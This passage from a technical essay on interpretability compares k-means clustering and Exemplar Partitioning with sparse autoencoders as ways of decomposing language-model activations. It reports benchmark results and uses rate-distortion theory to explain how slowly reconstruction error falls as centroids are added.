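Three regions match the final colour perfectly. Seven regions match the ordered pairs almost perfectly, and a separate search over thresholds found a solution with six regions for the six pairs. With 29 regions, the pairs split, presumably by number, since nothing else in the text varies. The dictionary does not group the prompts by background colour at any resolution.

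In a second version, yellow appeared only in brackets, in half of the 200 prompts. There were two regions at coarse resolution, red and blue, and four at finer resolution, because yellow split both the red and the blue region instead of getting a region of its own.

The prompts are very artificial, and six combinations are too few to say anything about exponential growth. But the experiment does show the order in which the splits happen, and shows that some information survives in the distances. With three regions, the nearest exemplar always matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the background colour. A code that recorded both would preserve the background, but it would no longer be one-hot. Rumbelow notes that even then, being near A and near B is not the same as being the sum of A and B.

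### Probing and editing

Rumbelow also used SAEBench's probing tests to measure how well a classifier can predict properties of a text, such as topic, sentiment, profession and language, from the regions that the text's tokens fall into. One classifier received the fraction of tokens in each region. Another received the average of the raw activations over the same tokens, and its accuracy was 0.959.

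The ratio of the two accuracies overstates how good the regions are, because guessing also gets some answers right. The last column below shows how much of the improvement over guessing remains, assuming guessing is right half the time.

| Regions | Share of full-probe accuracy | Share of the improvement over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | 82% | about 62% |
| 1,193 | 85% | about 69% |
| 5,129 | 89% | about 77% |
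| 20,295 | 90.5% | about 80% |

These results are respectable for a code that stores only a region index for each token. With 203 regions, the index takes less than 8 bits and replaces 2,304 numbers. Using a hundred times as many regions raises the share of full-probe accuracy by only 8.5 percentage points.

However, the classifiers received an average of the one-hot codes for each text's tokens, not a single one-hot code. The tokens of a 100-token text can fall into as many as 100 regions, so the averaged code may have 100 nonzero entries. A classifier can then add up the entries for all the regions associated with a property, as a linear probe does when it finds "red" in Olah's local code. Success at this task shows that the regions jointly contain information about the property, but not that any single region represents it.

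In the single-coordinate tests, a classifier using only the most informative of the 203 regions scored 0.641, compared with 0.652 for one using only the most informative dimension of the raw activation. Assigning tokens to the nearest region mean instead of the nearest exemplar gave 0.653, effectively the same as the raw activation's score.

A single raw dimension is a weak baseline, though, because if features are directions in superposition, there is little reason to expect any of the 2,304 dimensions to correspond to a property of the text. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same test on a sparse autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and its best single entry averaged 0.722. By Chanin's estimate, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035, and the difference here is about twice that. With five coordinates,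 the sparse autoencoder reached 0.852, the raw activation 0.780, and Exemplar Partitioning 0.708. The comparison favors the sparse autoencoder, which had about 65,000 entries to choose from, but even with 5,129 regions, Exemplar Partitioning's best single region scored only 0.661.

Editing is a harder test than prediction. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around facts such as a city's continent, country and language. A researcher runs a model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the continent with the corresponding part from a text about Tokyo. If the model answers "Asia", the replacement worked. The *cause* score is the proportion of replacements that work. The *isolation* score is the proportion that leave other facts unchanged, so that the model still says people in Paris speak French. The *disentanglement*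 score is the average of the two.

Exemplar Partitioning with 203 regions had a cause score of 0.060 using region means and 0.051 using exemplars. Chanin's average for the sparse autoencoder was 0.676, and the difference is far too large to be noise. The isolation scores were 0.492 and 0.529, so the edits disturbed other facts about half the time, even though they almost never changed the intended one.

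For this test, Rumbelow let the code keep a magnitude along with the region, as in gain-shape vector quantization. One entry with a magnitude still accounted for only about half the variance of the activations, and an edit made through the code loses much of the rest.

Part of the weakness probably comes from the small codebook. RAVEL contains 3,552 cities, but the codebook's 203 regions have to cover every kind of text. Paris and Tokyo may well fall into the same region, and if so, exchanging their codes changes nothing. Rumbelow reports no RAVEL scores for finer dictionaries.

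More regions would help with cause but not with isolation. If the codebook had a separate region for every city, replacing the entry for Paris with the entry for Tokyo would change the continent to Asia, but also the country, the language and the time zone. In the extreme case, cause would be 1 and isolation 0, for a disentanglement score of 0.5, below the 0.706 Chanin measured for the sparse autoencoder. To change only the continent, the codebook would need an entry for a Paris in Asia, and no text would have produced one.

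### Regions that people can read

The regions can still be useful. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in text, Exemplar Partitioning did better than the best sparse autoencoder baseline. The test uses 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person", and each has texts that contain it and texts that do not. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept ranks above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

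Rumbelow built a dictionary of 5,796 regions for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, she used 144 labelled texts to choose the best region, then tested that region on 72 others. The average score was 0.937. A sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features reached 0.911 under the same selection rule, and methods that fit a direction to the labelled activations reached 0.946. Producing the regions took 3.6 million activations, compared with 4 billion for the sparse autoencoder.

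The choice of concepts should, if anything, have favoured the sparse autoencoder, since *AxBench* took them from descriptions that language models wrote for sparse autoencoder features. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.931. Many of the concepts are evidently easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

More importantly, the 0.937 comes from using the mean of the chosen region as a direction, not from a one-hot code. A text's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens' activations and that mean, whether or not the token belongs to the region. The direction can therefore detect a feature in an activation that belongs to a different region.

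The same dictionary scored only 0.832 with exemplars in place of means. The centroid formula suggests that this is because an exemplar contains all the incidental features of one activation at full strength, while averaging shrinks those that vary within the region. A mean therefore contains mostly what the region's members share, plus a background that is similar in every region.

Riya Tyagi, commenting on Rumbelow's work, pointed out that choosing the best region for each concept shows only that a good one exists. She also asked how well yes-or-no membership in a region would separate the texts. Her main worry was that a concept may have no region that contains all its instances and nothing else. One region might collect activations for happiness, yellow and sunshine, and another those for happiness, delicious and tasty. Either would help tell happy texts from sad ones, but neither is the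 happiness region. She accepted that a network might have two representations of happiness, in which case two regions would be correct. Clustering alone cannot distinguish this from a single feature that the codebook has split.

Another of Rumbelow's experiments shows that a region can be very informative when much of the activation is constant. She took 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without using it. At two fixed positions at the start of each reply, she looked for regions that contained activations from the trained model but none from the original. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one such region had the secret word among the four vocabulary items closest to its mean. The secret word stands out more at those positions because they always contain the same two formatting tokens, which fixes much of what would normally dominate the activation.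 Picking the right region without knowing the word is harder. A rule that used only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained model found the word in 13 models.

K-means gives readable regions too. A 2026 study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, clustered a million activations from layer 20 into 64 regions and then repeatedly split each region in two until there were 2,048. To test whether the regions made sense, the study gave another language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single region and the other from 20 different regions, and had it identify which was which. The model was right about 97% of the time for the k-means regions and about 79% of the time for a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features.

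The study suggests that the difference arose because the snippets were the 20 best examples for each region or feature, chosen from pools of very different sizes. With 64 regions, each had about 161,000 candidates, so the best 20 were the top 0.01%. The sparse autoencoder had only about 39 candidates per feature, so its best 20 included roughly half of them, many presumably weak. The 97% is good evidence that the middle of a region is coherent, but poor evidence that regions are more coherent than sparse autoencoder features. It also provides little evidence about activations near the boundaries.

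### Readable units that are not components

The regions in Qwen also look much as one would expect if activations were sums of features. Three of the 2,048 regions collect the word "in", one after a verb, one in medical texts and one at the start of a sentence. Each has an obvious label that combines the word with its context. One of the original 64 regions was for biomedical material, so the medical subject apparently contributes enough to some tokens' activations to determine their region, while for "in" it only divides a region that the word has already determined. Someone who wanted every activation with a medical feature would have to combine parts of many regions across the codebook.

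Labels make this easy to overlook. Rumbelow warns that if grammatical role always occurs with a heavier feature for the word, a label based on what a region's members share may mention only the word, even where regions differ by role. She suggests subtracting neighbouring regions before labelling, but leaves this for future work. The subtraction would work in the colour example, because subtracting English red from French red leaves only the difference between the languages.

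Her comparison with a sparse autoencoder is also consistent with finer regions being narrower conjunctions. She matched regions to features by the tokens that scored highest for each. The share of region means with a close counterpart among the autoencoder's features fell from about 20% with 203 regions to 11% with 20,295. A low match rate does not prove that either method has missed something, and the autoencoder's features are not a perfect record of the network's own.

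K-means can produce readable groups even when the data contain none. *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) examines k-means on simulated and real psychological measurements. Many such measurements combine the effects of several partly independent factors, which tends to produce a continuous cloud of points. K-means still divides this cloud into groups such as a "low profile" and a "high profile", although the people do not fall into two kinds. When the simulated data did come from two distinct groups, k-means recovered them almost perfectly. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the clarity of the labels whether the groups are real.

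Repeating the clustering is a better check. Rumbelow built dictionaries of about 4,900 regions from the same data in five different orders and matched their regions by the cosine similarity of their means. Regions with many members pointing in similar directions matched well. The average similarity was 0.83 in the top fifth by her measure of stability and 0.62 in the bottom fifth. She notes that where activations are spread evenly, the boundaries are arbitrary and change with the order of the data. But even a perfectly stable region may be a conjunction, as in the colour example, where all sixteen combinations would reappear in every run.

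The Qwen study also tested whether centroids affect the model's behaviour. In one example the prompt ended in "import java", and the author replaced the last activation with one pointing towards the centroid for "org" in Java import statements. The model then imported packages from "org" instead of "java". In another, the centroid for a full stop made the model begin a new sentence in the middle of an old one. Centroids can therefore have causal effects, at least in these two cases. But the replacement changes the whole direction of the activation, so the model continues as if the token had been different. A decomposition would make it possible to change one property of the token without changing the others.

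## How slowly k-means error falls as centroids are added

The covering bound limits a codebook's worst error, but k-means minimises the average error. Engineers worked out how the average error depends on K long before anyone clustered activations, because they faced the same problem when digitising speech and pictures. They call it *quantization*, which means replacing each data point with an entry from a finite list. Statisticians developed k-means separately in the 1960s. *Quantization*, Gray and Neuhoff's (1998) survey of the field, describes k-means as a quantizer with a fixed number of entries that minimises squared error.

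### The information in a region number

A one-hot code replaces an activation with the number of its region. With K centroids, writing that number takes log₂ K bits, so the code conveys at most log₂ K bits about the activation. This limit is 10 bits for 1,024 centroids and 14 bits for 16,384, rising by one bit each time the number of centroids doubles.

The code carries less than this if some regions are much more common than others. Suppose one of 16,384 regions contains half the activations and the others share the rest equally. The region number then carries 8 bits on average, as much as it would with 256 equally common regions.

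Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression turns this limit on bits into a limit on error. It uses *mutual information*, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits that an approximation Y gives about an activation X. The *distortion–rate function* is the smallest average error that any approximation can have if it gives at most R bits:

$$D(R) = \min_{I(X;Y)\,\le\,R} \; E\,\lVert X - Y\rVert^2$$

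The minimum covers every rule for choosing Y given X, including random ones. Assigning each activation to one of K centroids is one such rule, and it gives at most log₂ K bits. The distortion of k-means therefore cannot be lower than D(log₂ K), however good the algorithm or its starting point. As Gray and Neuhoff explain, Shannon also proved that codes can get arbitrarily close to this limit if they encode long sequences of data points together. K-means encodes activations one at a time, so its distortion usually stays somewhat above the limit.

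### Ten attributes with sixteen values

Suppose an activation encodes ten independent attributes. Each attribute has 16 equally likely values, each value has its own direction, and all 160 directions are orthonormal. Specifying one attribute takes 4 bits, so all ten take 40 bits. A one-hot code therefore needs 2⁴⁰ centroids, or about 1.1 trillion, to reproduce every activation exactly.

A sparse sum code conveys the same 40 bits with ten choices of 4 bits each, for which 160 directions are enough.

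With fewer centroids, the obvious approach is to resolve the attributes one at a time. Sixteen centroids can distinguish all the values of one attribute, leaving the other nine unresolved. The attributes contribute equally to the variance, so this explains 10% of it. Resolving a second attribute means splitting every region into 16, which takes 256 centroids and explains 20%. Each further 10% requires 16 times as many centroids.

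Three attributes take 12 bits to specify and four take 16. A codebook of 16,384 centroids has 14 bits, so linear interpolation gives 35% of the variance explained. A codebook that resolves one attribute at a time explains slightly less, 32%. Once it has resolved three attributes, it has four centroids left for each combination of their values. These can sort the fourth attribute's values into four groups, which explains only a fifth of that attribute's variance.

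| Centroids | Bits | Explained, one attribute at a time | Limit for any codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 10% | 10.2% |
| 4,096 | 12 | 30% | 30.6% |
| 16,384 | 14 | 32% | 35.7% |
| 65,536 | 16 | 40% | 40.8% |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 50% | 51.0% |
| 4.3 billion | 32 | 80% | 81.5% |
| 1.1 trillion | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The last column comes from the distortion–rate function. Its values are slightly above the straight line because a code can save bits by tolerating a few mistakes. The best strategy encodes nothing about some attributes and, for each of the others, gives a value that is right 15 times out of 16. This takes 3.42 bits per attribute instead of 4 and still explains 87% of the attribute's variance. Each bit then explains 2.55% of the total variance, compared with 2.5% on the straight line. The advantage disappears as the code approaches 40 bits, because exact coding allows no mistakes.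 Joint codes for many attributes can get close to this limit, but with only ten, there may be no codebook that reaches it.

Weidmann and Vetterli (2001), in *Rate Distortion Behavior of Sparse Sources*, found almost the same curve for a closely related problem. They considered a list of N numbers in which a single 1 appears at a random position and the rest are 0, and they measured error by counting wrong entries. Their optimal code either names a position or returns all zeros, which amounts to not answering. A wrong position costs two errors and no answer costs one. For most of its range the error is exactly

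$$D = 1 - \frac{R}{\log_2 (N-1)}$$

With N = 16 and 1.4 bits (each attribute's share of 14 bits), the formula gives an error reduction of about 36%.

The line is nearly straight, so each added bit explains about the same amount of additional variance. Because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of K, the variance explained does too. Doubling a codebook from 1,000 to 2,000 centroids therefore explains about as much additional variance as doubling it from one million to two million.

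### Any fifty of many features

The line is also nearly straight when any s of F features can be active, provided s is small compared with F. Weidmann and Vetterli conclude that a nearly optimal code can list the exact positions of active features until it runs out of bits.

For F = 16,384 and s = 50, numbering every combination takes 486 bits, or about 9.7 bits per feature. If the directions are orthonormal and the strengths equal, a codebook of 16,384 centroids can explain only about 3% of the variance. Using one centroid per feature and assigning each activation to the centroid of one of its 50 features explains 2%. Each additional feature that a centroid specifies explains another 2% and multiplies the number of centroids by roughly 840. Explaining half the variance would take about 10⁷³ centroids.

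The average error also falls extremely slowly as centroids are added when features combine freely and have similar weights. The numbers would therefore be large even without the requirement that every activation be close to its centroid.

### Unequal weights

Variance explained can rise much faster if a few features dominate. For example, suppose three independent attributes each have ten equally likely values, again with orthonormal directions, but have strengths 3, 2 and 1. An attribute's variance is proportional to the square of its strength, so the variances are in the ratio 9:4:1.

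| Centroids | Attributes resolved | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | strength 3 | 64% |
| 100 | strengths 3 and 2 | 93% |
| 1,000 | all three | 100% |

Like the small codebooks for colour words, the codebook of 100 centroids contains no information about the lightest attribute. Its error is still low because that attribute accounts for only 7% of the variance. But the attribute carries a third of the information, since each of the three attributes takes 3.3 bits to specify.

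The discrepancy grows as the missing attribute gets weaker. If we add a fourth attribute with ten values and a strength of 0.3, the codebook of 1,000 centroids still explains 99.4% of the variance, but representing the new attribute too would take 10,000 centroids. An analyst looking only at the score would see no reason to add more. The network might still depend on the fourth attribute, because a later layer can amplify a weak direction.

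A low score can also be misleading. In the example with ten equal attributes, 4,096 centroids explain only 30% of the variance but represent three of the attributes perfectly. Variance explained is the share of squared length that a code accounts for, so it indicates how many features the code represents only if the features have similar variances.

### A continuous cloud

So far, an active feature has always had the same strength. This allowed only finitely many activations, so enough centroids could reduce the error to zero. If activations vary continuously, no finite set of centroids can represent them all exactly, and the error depends on how finely the centroids divide the space.

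Suppose the activations fill a d-dimensional region evenly. K centroids divide it into K cells of roughly equal volume. Halving the width of the cells in every direction takes 2ᵈ times as many of them, so the width is proportional to K^(−1/d). The squared error is proportional to the square of the width:

$$D \approx c\,K^{-2/d}$$

This relation is called the *high-resolution law*, and its constant c depends on the number of dimensions and the data distribution. Paul Zador proved it in his 1963 thesis, though Gray and Neuhoff note that the results were not published until 1982 and were little known outside Bell Laboratories for years. Gersho's *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization* (1979) gave a simpler, informal derivation that also covers uneven distributions. He assumed that the density is almost constant within each cell and that the cells have the same shape everywhere. The best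 codebook then has smaller cells where the data are denser, sized so that each cell contributes equally to the total error.

In 20 dimensions, the squared error D is proportional to K^(−1/10), so halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many centroids. Halving the typical distance to a centroid, which reduces the squared error to a quarter, takes about a million times as many. In 512 dimensions, even halving the squared error takes 2²⁵⁶ times as many.

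The law places conditions on the distribution. *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) states the theorem for distributions that are not purely singular, meaning that at least part of the probability has a density over the d-dimensional space. It also requires extreme values to be sufficiently rare. When features are simply on or off, all the probability is on separate points, so there is no density. For this case, the *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) gives a limit of zero for the error times K^(2/d), so the error eventually falls faster than K^(−2/d). With ten attributes, the error reaches zero at 2⁴⁰ centroids.

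The relevant dimension may also be smaller than the number of entries in the activation. *Asymptotic quantization on Riemannian manifolds via covering growth estimates* (2024) extends the law to curved surfaces, where d is the dimension of the surface. If activations with 512 entries all lay on a smooth five-dimensional surface, halving the squared error would take only 5.7 times as many centroids.

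K must also be very large. As a rule of thumb, Gray and Neuhoff consider the law fairly accurate from about 3 bits per dimension and useful for comparisons from about 2. In 20 dimensions, even 2 bits per dimension requires 2⁴⁰ centroids. A codebook of 16,384 centroids in 512 dimensions has 0.027 bits per dimension, far below both thresholds. At 1 bit per dimension or less, they recommend Shannon's theory instead.

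### The Gaussian bound

Shannon's function has a simple formula when the data are Gaussian and vary equally in all d directions. If σ² is the total variance, a codebook with K centroids must satisfy

$$D \;\ge\; \sigma^2\, 2^{-2\log_2 K/d}$$

The right-hand side equals σ²K^(−2/d), so it has the same exponent as the high-resolution law. But this bound holds for every K, including the small codebooks that the high-resolution law does not cover.

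For d = 512 and K = 16,384, the distortion is at least 2^(−28/512), or about 96.3%, of the variance, so the centroids can explain at most 3.7%. Doubling the number of centroids raises this limit to 4.0%. Explaining 10% of the variance takes at least 500 billion centroids, and explaining half takes at least 2^256.

The result is much stronger than the bound that Ding and He derived from principal components. Their bound falls to zero once K exceeds the number of dimensions, so with 16,384 centroids in 512 dimensions it would allow zero error.

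The 3.7% limit applies to Gaussian data, not to all 512-dimensional activations. Gray and Neuhoff explain that the Gaussian distribution has the highest distortion–rate function of all distributions with the same covariance, which specifies how much the data vary in each direction. Non-Gaussian structure can only lower this function.

In the ten-attribute example, the 160 directions span only 150 dimensions, because exactly one value of each attribute is always active. The variance is equal in all 150. For a Gaussian cloud with this covariance, 16,384 centroids could explain at most 12% of the variance. Using the same number of centroids to resolve the attributes one at a time explains 32%, because the data consist of separate points that centroids can match. These activations are therefore easier to cluster than a Gaussian cloud, although coding them exactly still takes many centroids because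 they are compositional.

### Reverse water-filling

Real data rarely vary equally in all directions. If they are Gaussian, we can rotate the axes to the principal components, which are independent. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) describes this step as turning correlations into differences in variance. We then have to decide how to divide log₂ K bits among these directions, whose variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on.

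Reducing the error in one direction from λᵢ to Dᵢ takes ½ log₂(λᵢ/Dᵢ) bits, a formula that *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) writes out for unequal variances. Each bit cuts the error in its direction to a quarter, so it helps most where the remaining error is largest. The best procedure is to spend bits on the direction with the largest variance until its error has fallen to the level of the second-largest, then reduce both together until they reach the third, and so on. When the bits run out, all the directions that received any have the same error θ, while the others keep their original variance:

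$$D = \sum_i \min(\lambda_i, \theta), \qquad \log_2 K = \sum_{\lambda_i > \theta} \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\theta}$$

This is called *reverse water-filling*, and θ is the water level. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) states that when the code has very few bits, only the directions with the largest variance receive any.

Suppose the variances in the 512-dimensional example are unequal. The total variance is 100, 8 directions have variance 5 each, and the other 504 share the remaining 60 equally, about 0.12 each. With 16,384 centroids, the best allocation assigns all 14 bits to the 8 large directions, 1.75 bits each, and none to the other 504. The combined error of the 8 large directions falls from 40 to 3.5, so the codebook can explain up to 36% of the total variance, ten times as much as with equal variances.

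Progress slows sharply after that. At about 3 million centroids, the error in each large direction has fallen to 0.12, the same as in the small directions, and the limit on variance explained is 39%. From then on, each additional bit is spread across all 512 directions, and doubling the codebook raises the limit by less than 0.2 percentage points. A curve of variance explained against K may therefore rise quickly and then flatten while most of the variance remains unexplained, so flattening does not mean that the codebook has captured all the structure in the data.

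Reverse water-filling assumes that the same directions matter for every data point, so the covariance determines in advance which directions get bits. Weidmann and Vetterli contrast this with sparse signals, where the large coefficients appear in different places each time and a code has to use bits to specify where they are. Sparse features with varying strengths require bits for both which features are active and how strong they are.

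### Features with varying strengths

Suppose that each active feature has a strength that varies continuously. A code must then convey which features are active and how strong each one is. György, Linder and Zeger (1999), in *On the Rate-Distortion Function of Random Vectors and Stationary Sources*, proved that when the allowed error is small, the two costs simply add up. For orthonormal directions, s active features and Gaussian strengths with variance τ², their result becomes

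$$\log_2 K \;\approx\; H + \frac{s}{2}\log_2\frac{s\tau^2}{D}$$

Here H is the number of bits needed to specify which features are active. The second term has the same form as the Gaussian formula, with s in place of d. György and colleagues show that the effective dimension of such data is the expected number of active features, not the total number of features or the length of the activation.

In the example with ten attributes, H is 40 bits. If the strength of each active value varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 2⁴⁰ centroids that were exact at fixed strength leave about 9% of the variance unexplained. Reducing this to 1% means locating each of the ten strengths about three times as precisely, which multiplies the number of centroids by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Each further halving of the error takes 32 times as many centroids. The sparse sum code still needs only 160 directions,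 because its coefficients record the strengths.

Identifying which 50 of 16,384 features are active takes 486 bits, and each halving of the remaining error takes another 25. A one-hot code therefore needs 34 million times as many centroids for each halving.

If some features' strengths vary more than others', the code should not describe them all with equal precision. Each set of active features produces its own Gaussian cloud, so the activations form a mixture of these clouds. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) shows that a code that knows which cloud a data point came from should allocate bits by reverse water-filling, with a single water level for all the clouds. Strengths whose variance is below that level receive no bits, even when their features are active.

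Identifying the active features is worthwhile only if the code has enough bits to do so. Weidmann and Vetterli illustrate this with a signal whose coordinates are each zero with probability 0.89 and otherwise Gaussian. The simplest code first lists which coordinates are nonzero and then describes their values. The list takes half a bit per coordinate, and the error does not fall until the list is complete. Each further bit per coordinate then reduces the error by a factor of about 300,000, compared with a factor of four for an ordinary Gaussian signal. With 100 such coordinates, the list alone takes 50 bits, so a one-hot code would need about 10¹⁵ centroids before its error began to fall this quickly. Smaller codebooks can do better than this simple code by recording only the largest values, but they leave out the weaker features.

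When features are rare, any code with a small error needs almost as many bits as it takes to list which features are present. Chang (2009), in *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, raised the best known lower bound for this kind of signal by p log₂(1/p) bits per coordinate, where p is the probability that a coordinate is nonzero. As p approaches zero, this increase becomes almost equal to the number of bits in the list, and the lower bound nearly meets what the simple code achieves. A one-hot code therefore needs enough centroids to supply nearly all of those bits.

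## How well k-means reconstructs language model activations

K-means with 16,384 centroids explained 75% of the variance in a language model's 512-dimensional activations at one layer and 87% at another. If the activations were Gaussian and varied equally in all 512 dimensions, that many centroids could explain at most 3.7%. The figures come from Heimersheim (2025), who ran the experiment over a weekend and warned that he had not vetted it to the standard of a paper.

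Heimersheim wanted to test an argument for SAEs. An SAE can describe 512 numbers with about 100 active entries and still explain most of the variance, which he initially took as fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. But an SAE might also score well just because the activations fall into clusters, in which case an ordinary clustering method should do about as well.

### Pythia-70M

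The network was Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model from EleutherAI. Heimersheim collected its activations at layers 3 and 4 (counting from zero) on web text cut into passages of 128 tokens. He ran k-means with 4,096 and 16,384 centroids, the same dictionary sizes as the SAEs he compared it with, and trained it on either 100,000 or 1 million activations. With 1 million, k-means explained the following shares of the variance:

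| Centroids | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| 16,384 | 87.4% | 75.1% |

The better SAEs often explained more than 90% of the variance, and k-means did about as well as the simplest kind of SAE. On a logarithmic plot, the scores for k-means and the SAEs fell roughly on one line. Letting the chosen centroid vary in magnitude, as in gain-shape vector quantization, helped slightly. Heimersheim concluded that the result is not evidence for or against SAEs. He thought the SAEs might be weak, though they were the best he could find for a model of this size.

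He tried a hybrid method too. It reproduces the activation exactly along the first few principal components and uses clustering for the rest. With 16,384 dictionary entries in total, Heimersheim got these results:

| Principal components | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 87.7% |
| 200 | 97.0% | 92.5% |

The hybrid did about as well as the simplest SAEs. It is no longer a one-hot code, because it stores a number for every principal component as well as a region.

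### The corrected formula

Heimersheim first reported that k-means explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active entries could match it. Josh Engels, another interpretability researcher, tried to reproduce this and got only 60% on Pythia. When he used Heimersheim's formula for variance explained, his score rose to 72%. Engels and Adam Karvonen, the lead author of SAEBench, then found two problems with the calculation.

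The smaller mistake was that Heimersheim had not subtracted the mean when he computed the total variance. This makes the total too large, so a given reconstruction error looks like a smaller fraction of it. Correcting the mistake lowered the scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. With 16,384 centroids at layer 4, for example, the score fell from 82.6% to 75.1%.

The larger problem was that he had compared scores from two different formulas. For k-means he used the ordinary definition, which divides total error by total variance. His SAE scores came from SAEBench, which at the time divided each activation's squared error by its own squared distance from the mean and then averaged these ratios.

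The two formulas can give very different answers. Suppose 99 activations are each at a squared distance of 1 from the mean, and a code reconstructs each with a squared error of 0.5. One more activation is at a squared distance of 1,000, with a squared error of 10. The ordinary definition gives about 95% of the variance explained, because the distant activation contributes most of the variance and has a small error relative to its distance. Averaging the ratios gives about 50%, because that activation is only one of the 100 being averaged.

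Heimersheim found that the two were roughly proportional across SAEs at a given layer, so either works for ranking SAEs. But mixing them had made k-means look better than it was. He corrected this by using the ordinary definition for every method. His published code computes both, and its last activity was on 11 February 2025, so the corrected experiment dates from then or slightly earlier.

Readers still have to check which formula a paper uses. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) computes the "explained variance" of SAEs without subtracting the mean, and says the result is really the fraction of the activations' squared length that the SAE recovers.

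### GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B

Engels also tried k-means on GPT-2 activations, which have 768 dimensions. With 3,072 centroids, k-means explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active entries. An SAE with four active entries did about as well as k-means. Engels advised treating the figures cautiously until he had checked his code.

It is surprising that the SAE needed four entries to match k-means, because there are about 3.7 trillion ways to choose four entries out of 3,072, and the SAE also records a magnitude for each. The SAE's encoder may be part of the explanation, since it picks entries with a single matrix multiplication and a cutoff and can miss a better combination. For k-means, Engels searched for the nearest centroid, which is the best possible choice for a one-hot code.

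Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning on Gemma-2-2B, representing each activation by one of 203 regions and a magnitude. This explained 53.1% of the variance with region means as the dictionary entries and 49.6% with exemplars. She also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well it could still predict text. On a scale where 1 means no loss of accuracy, region means scored 0.524 and exemplars scored 0.455.

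These figures do not show that Gemma's activations are harder to cluster than Pythia's, because the methods also differed. Rumbelow's dictionary had about one eightieth as many entries as Heimersheim's larger codebook, and her method, unlike k-means, does not directly minimise the squared error that the score measures. Both differences tend to lower her score, while including the magnitude tends to raise it, because it gives the code information that a region number lacks. The choice of layer, tokens and variance formula can also shift the score.

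Other work on clustering, including Rumbelow's tests of larger dictionaries and the Qwen study, has mostly measured things other than reconstruction. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) compares k-means and SAEs of the same dictionary size on recommender systems. The two methods ranked films about equally well on film ratings, but the SAE did better on every measure on shopping data. The centroids overlapped much more than the SAE's directions. In one of the film models, the average cosine similarity between two centroids was 0.29, while SAE directions were nearly at right angles. We would expect the centroids to overlap like this from the centroid formula.

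### The effective dimension

The Gaussian bound also gives a rough idea of how many dimensions matter. Solving it for d gives the largest number of equally varying dimensions that is compatible with an unexplained fraction D/σ²:

$$d = \frac{2\log_2 K}{\log_2(\sigma^2/D)}$$

At layer 3 of Pythia-70M, 16,384 centroids left 12.6% of the variance unexplained, so d is 28/2.99, or about 9. At layer 4 they left 24.9% unexplained, so d is about 14. Engels's figures for GPT-2 give a d of about 8. In each case, if the activations had a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in more than d dimensions, no codebook of the same size could have explained as much of the variance.

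A large part of the variance lies in a few directions and the rest is spread thinly over many, so these estimates do not mean that the activations lie in a space of 9 or 14 dimensions. In the hybrid method, even 100 principal components together with more than 16,000 centroids left 5% of the variance unexplained at layer 3 and 12% at layer 4.

Adding centroids gives similar evidence. With nine equal dimensions, going from 4,096 to 16,384 centroids would remove about 26% of the remaining error, but at layer 3 it removed only 12%. At layer 4 it removed 11%, compared with the 18% we would expect from 14 equal dimensions. K-means evidently explains most of the variance with its first few thousand centroids, after which adding more reduces the error slowly, as with the unequal Gaussian variances in the previous section.

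At layer 3, each doubling of the codebook added about 0.9 percentage points. Even if this pace continued, getting from 87.4% to 95% would take almost nine more doublings, to about 7 million centroids. That is more than the number of activations in Heimersheim's larger sample. This is only a rough projection, because two codebook sizes are not enough to draw a reliable curve.

A high score can also come from a few dominant choices instead of a few dominant directions. For example, a codebook with 16,384 centroids can assign one to each of 16,384 words. If the word's identity accounts for most of the variance, the score will be high even if the codebook captures nothing else, as in the earlier example with unequal weights.

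### Overfitting and random data

Another possible explanation is that k-means had memorised its sample. Suppose the activations were pure noise, and we divided N of them at random into K groups. The average of each group would be slightly closer to its members than the overall mean is, because each member is part of the average. With about N/K members per group, a codebook of these averages would appear to explain about K/N of the variance within the sample. K-means would appear to explain somewhat more, because it groups activations that happen to be close together.

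With 16,384 centroids and 100,000 activations, K/N is 16%, so overfitting could noticeably inflate a score measured on the training sample. With 1 million activations, K/N is only 1.6%, which is far too small to explain the results at either layer.

Heimersheim's published code also avoids this inflation by measuring the error on 100,000 held-out activations. These are not fully independent of the training sample, because the code shuffles all the tokens before splitting them, which puts tokens from the same passage in both sets. In the version with 100,000 training activations, each 128-token passage contributes about 33 tokens to each set. Names and topics that recur within a passage could therefore raise the score a little. Assigning each passage entirely to one set would remove this effect.

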